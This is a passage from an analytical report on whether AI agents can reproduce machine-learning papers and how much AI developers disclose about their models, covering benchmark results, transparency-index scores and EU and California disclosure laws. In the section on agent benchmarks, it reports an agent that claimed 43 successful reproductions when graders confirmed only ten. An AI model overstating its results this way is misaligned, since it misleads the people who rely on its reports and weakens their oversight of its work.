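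In April 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. The researchers also had people with machine-learning PhDs attempt three of the papers. The best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for an agent using o1. Neither people nor agents came close to reproducing everything, even though they had clarifications from the original authors that are not in the published papers.

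Scores have risen a lot since then on a cheaper version of the test, which grades the code without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it in 2025. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% for a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.5% for a rival, DeepCode. But code that looks right can still give the wrong results. For o1, Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on the two versions, with the full score averaging about 0.45 times the code-only score plus 5 points. By that formula, 73.7% would correspond to a full score of about 38%, though the formula may not hold for newer systems.

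Running the code reveals much more. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. It sorted the papers by what the original authors had released, which makes it the most direct test so far of how much each asset helps.

| What the authors released besides the paper | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
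|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but the data is public | 33 | 15% |

Performance was clearly worse without the code. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 41% in the first group to 12% in the last, which is unlikely to be chance. Its drop from 41% to 27% without the weights could be chance. The papers in the three groups also differ in other ways, so the missing assets may not explain the whole gap.

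More surprisingly, the agents failed on most papers even when they had everything. On another test, CORE-Bench, recent models can almost always rerun a paper's code, but the test includes only papers whose code was known to work. Real releases are messier. Some of the packages wouldn't install on Salunkhe and colleagues' chips, and for seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper. Across all the runs, the agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

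The agents were also poor judges of their own work. One claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the graders' program confirmed only ten. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) proposes a workflow for this problem, in which the agent has to save evidence for each result and can't rely on a confident final message.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents available would probably do better. Two other tests from 2026 suggest that they would still often fail. In *PRBench* (2026), which uses physics papers, an agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 34%, and no agent produced correct numbers from a paper on any task. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study of papers from ICML 2026, in which agents could use the original authors' materials. The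 agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims.

Some of these failures may occur because the papers leave out details that an agent needs. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) treats the missing details as tacit knowledge, meaning things researchers know from practice and don't write down. One of the systems it tests, AutoReproduce, looks for these details in the code of related papers.

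### What remains after the code is written

Agents do best when they can check their work as they go. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* covers MirrorCode, a test in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The agent could freely run the original program and compare outputs, which someone working from a paper on an unreleased model can't do. None of the models could rebuild the largest programs, but the $251 price suggests that some of the engineering in a reproduction could become much cheaper.

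Rethink Priorities estimated that having OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months on its version of GPT-3. An agent that could write such code in a few days would remove much of that delay. It would help less with the data, because it can't download a dataset that the developer has kept secret. *RECLAIM* avoids this problem by excluding papers whose datasets aren't available. An agent can write a program to collect and filter a new dataset, but the developer's choices about which data to keep may be a large part of why the original model was good.

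Compute is an even bigger obstacle. Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents at most 96 hours on an H100 chip for each paper, which costs $192 at the $2 an hour they assumed. They also chose the cheapest experiment that would support each paper's main claim. Training GPT-3 once would cost about 7,300 times as much at the prices in the earlier section on compute. But the agents had enough compute for these smaller experiments. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available time, so better agents could have achieved more with the same chips.

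At a larger scale, mistakes in the code cost far more. An agent could probably write a working version of GRPO from the published formula, but a model trained with it might score 30 on AIME 2024, as the DAPO team's did at first. The team had to train a large model to find out that it was learning nothing from problems it always got right. An agent could run those experiments, but someone would still have to pay for the chips.

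Nobody seems to have publicly reproduced a frontier model's complete training method from its technical report alone in 2026. AI companies may well have reproduced parts of one another's methods privately, since they have the chips and the data, but they have little reason to tell their competitors which parts worked.

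## What do developers now disclose in their papers?

The companies that build leading closed models no longer publish most of the method, which is one reason nobody has reproduced such a model from its technical report. A developer decides separately whether to release each detail in a paper, so it can give the number of layers but leave out the learning rate, or describe its safety tests but leave out the data.

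The table compares four models. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 columns cover OpenAI's papers on those models, and the last column covers *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on an open-weight model. The o3 column covers everything OpenAI had published about it, and draws mostly on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has released several newer models.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI o3 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
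|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 175 billion | Withheld | Withheld | 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion used per token |
| Architecture | Described in full | General type only | Withheld | Described in full |
| Data sources | Five collections, with proportions | "Public" and "licensed" | Almost nothing | Categories only |
| Hyperparameters | Given | Withheld | Withheld | Given |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Withheld | Withheld | Readers can estimate it: about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
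| Post-training | None | Outline | Outline | Method described |
| Safety results | Tests for bias, discussion of misuse | Tests by outside experts, effects of safeguards | Risk tests, names of outside evaluators, effects of safeguards | No section on safety |

OpenAI openly acknowledged the change in its GPT-4 report, stating that the document gives no further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method (quoted in Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

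### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek's report gives training details that would have been very useful to the Meta engineers who kept the OPT logbook. The learning rate rises to 0.0002 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there for most of the run and ends at 0.00002. The report also gives the largest batch (94.4 million tokens), the update rule for each type of weight, and the lengths of text DeepSeek trained on, which grew in stages from about 4,000 tokens to a million. It refers readers to the report on the previous model, DeepSeek-V3, for anything it doesn't specify.

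DeepSeek's loss sometimes jumped too, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router (the part that picks experts for each token) seemed to make worse. One of their two remedies was to stop updating the router in step with the rest of the model. DeepSeek admits it doesn't fully understand why the remedies work, but another team could still copy them and perhaps save weeks of trial and error.

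The post-training method is just as specific. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or programming, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. A single student model then writes its own text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities:

loss = Σ q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v))

As in the earlier section on distillation, p is the teacher's probability for token v and q is the student's. But here the weights are q, so the penalty is largest for tokens that have a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher.

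Data is the main gap in what developers disclose. DeepSeek devotes about nine pages to its software for training and running the model, and less than one to how it built its dataset of more than 32 trillion tokens. It lists the dataset's contents as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories".

Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can count the parameters. Users also need to know the architecture to run the model, so releasing the weights meant disclosing that too. DeepSeek chose to go further and publish its training settings and its remedies for instability, which nobody can work out from the weights.

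### Reasons to withhold and to publish

OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence about GPT-4, competition and safety. Competition explains more of what companies leave out. A table of hyperparameters is no use to a scammer, who can't afford the chips, though it could help a government or a rival laboratory. Misuse also can't explain why ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed none of the key facts about their models' environmental impact. (A rival could use energy figures to estimate compute, which may be part of the reason.)

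Lawsuits also affect what developers disclose about their training data, because a list of sources identifies possible claimants. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright suits discourage developers from saying what they trained on, and note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches, the final pre-training run and post-training. A competitor who learned the right hyperparameters from a paper could therefore save up to a fifth of the total. That matches the top of the range Cottier gave for GPT-3, although his range was a share of compute costs only. Data processing, the largest item, is also the one most reports describe in the least detail.

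Withholding can also mean waiting, as DeepMind did for a year with Gopher.

Researchers, however, want to publish. According to Shevlane, papers at the main AI conferences bring researchers status, and corporate laboratories use them to judge candidates for jobs and promotion. A company that forbids publication may therefore find it harder to hire. Other scientists can also check published results, which makes the company's claims more believable.

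Customers can push in the same direction. The three companies with the highest scores in the 2025 index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so asks more questions than someone using a chatbot.

None of these pressures seems to determine how much a company discloses. IBM earned every point for disclosing the data, compute and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies mostly choose how open to be. They are probably right, though IBM had less to lose than OpenAI, because few rivals would pay much to learn how to build a $10 million model.

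### Helping people judge a model without helping them build one

The last row of the first table shows the opposite pattern from the other rows. OpenAI discloses almost nothing about how to build o3 but a fair amount about how it tested the model, and DeepSeek does the reverse. The 2025 index shows the same split. The figures are the percentage of points each company earned, and the DeepSeek column is for R1, not V4.

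| | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired data | 17 | 8 | 25 | 33 | 100 |
| What the data contains | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Compute | 44 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 100 |
| The model's design | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Risks | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Safeguards in the model | 20 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

So a developer can publish information for judging a model and keep nearly everything else secret, but that information may not be good enough. If a company reports that its model failed to help with a dangerous task, outsiders need to know which questions the company asked and how hard it tried to get an answer. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of ability, and only IBM did so for its tests of risk.

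More companies could publish their test prompts without revealing many secrets, because a competitor can't learn from a test prompt how to train a model. But detailed questions about making a weapon might be dangerous to publish, and other developers could train on published questions, which would spoil the test.

None of the 13 companies published the percentage of test questions that appeared in its training data. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well without being able to do much else. A developer could search its own data for the questions and publish the percentage it found without releasing any of the data.

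The separation fails when outsiders want to know why a model behaves as it does. The developers of Apertus could trace its strange image captions to one dataset because they had the dataset. An outsider trying to do the same for a closed model needs the material a competitor would want. The practical solution is probably to show that material to a few people in confidence and let them publish their conclusions, which everyone else then has to take on trust. Anthropic now does this with METR.

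### Do companies disclose less than they used to?

The index is the obvious place to look for a trend, since it has appeared three times. Liang and Bommasani, who had drawn the distinction between direct and indirect assets a year earlier, helped to start it in 2023. It asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model, and each yes earns a point. But the team changed both the questions and the way it gathers answers:

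| Edition | Companies | Source of the answers | Questions | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | The original 100 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the team's own searches for six | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure, which let companies include information in their reports that they had never published before. On average, each company did so for about 17 of the questions.

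The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret, because the team deliberately made some questions stricter. In 2023, OpenAI earned 50% of the points for basic facts about its model and Google earned 67%. In 2025, both earned zero for information about the model. But the newer questions give a single point for all the basic facts together, including size and architecture, so a company that discloses only the kinds of input its model accepts now gets no credit.

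The list of companies changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined in 2025 with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and then stopped. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Among the notable models of 2025, API access was the most common form of release, and most of the models came without training code, according to Stanford's separate AI Index, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around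 it* (2026).

### Cottier's forecast

Cottier made a narrower prediction in 2022. He was 70% confident that in every later year, until AI transformed the world, the three leading developers of language models would publish less on average than they did in 2022. He had Google, DeepMind and OpenAI in mind, but the forecast applies to whichever three developers are leading. Google and DeepMind have since merged their AI research, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are a reasonable choice now.

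Because the index keeps changing, comparing the same few facts over time is a better test of the forecast. When Cottier wrote, Google and DeepMind had published the parameter counts and architectures of PaLM and Gopher. In 2025, none of the three leaders earned the index's point for disclosing basic facts about its main model. Cottier was therefore right about technical detail. He may even have been too cautious, since he still saw a strong incentive for leading laboratories to publish their hyperparameters, and only a few months later the GPT-4 report omitted the model's size and architecture.

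Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, although neither was its best. Leading developers also publish much more about risks than OpenAI did in the GPT-3 paper, and some now let outside evaluators report on what they find inside the company. But Cottier was writing about assets that help others catch up, and safety results mostly don't help with that. His forecast seems to have held through 2025. The evidence for 2026 is thinner, and we can't tell from one correct forecast whether 70% was the right level of confidence.

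He also gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to spread the technology. That has held so far. DeepSeek estimates that V4 is three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models generally lag by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete. Outsiders can therefore read a detailed recipe for a model nearly as good as the best, even though the leading developers have stopped publishing theirs.

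### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act now requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. On the official template, companies list the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but they can describe licensed and private data much more vaguely. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and fines became possible a year later. For models already on the market when it took effect, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

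Large companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. They used their own scheme to assess five summaries published by other developers. Apertus got top marks, and only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Small teams can write an adequate summary, so the work involved is a poor excuse for a company of Google's size not to publish one.

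The Act also requires documentation that the public never sees. A developer must record its model's size, architecture, training method, data, compute and energy use, and give the record to the authorities on request. It must also give a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. Regulators can get the information that would help a competitor, but must keep it confidential. Wan and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice encourages developers to consider making some of this information public, but can't force them to.

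Open-source models are exempt from this documentation, though not from the public summary. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and its developer must publish the weights, architecture and usage information. The developer doesn't have to publish the training code or data. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

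The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By the formula from the section on compute, pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3% below the threshold. The formula leaves out some of the work, and the estimate excludes post-training, so the real total may well be above the threshold.

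The EU's test for open source is less demanding than the Open Source Initiative's, which requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases against the Initiative's definition, and none included the required information about the data.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers only training data. Developers of generative AI systems offered in the state must post a general summary of that data on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted, personal or AI-generated material.

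Neither public summary would much help researcher B, who wants to build a model from a paper. B would get something between a general description and a list of sources, without the proportions, filters or processing code. A large laboratory might compare the list of web domains with its own and find a few it had missed. The summaries are more useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a company trained on its articles, or to a privacy regulator deciding which company to investigate.
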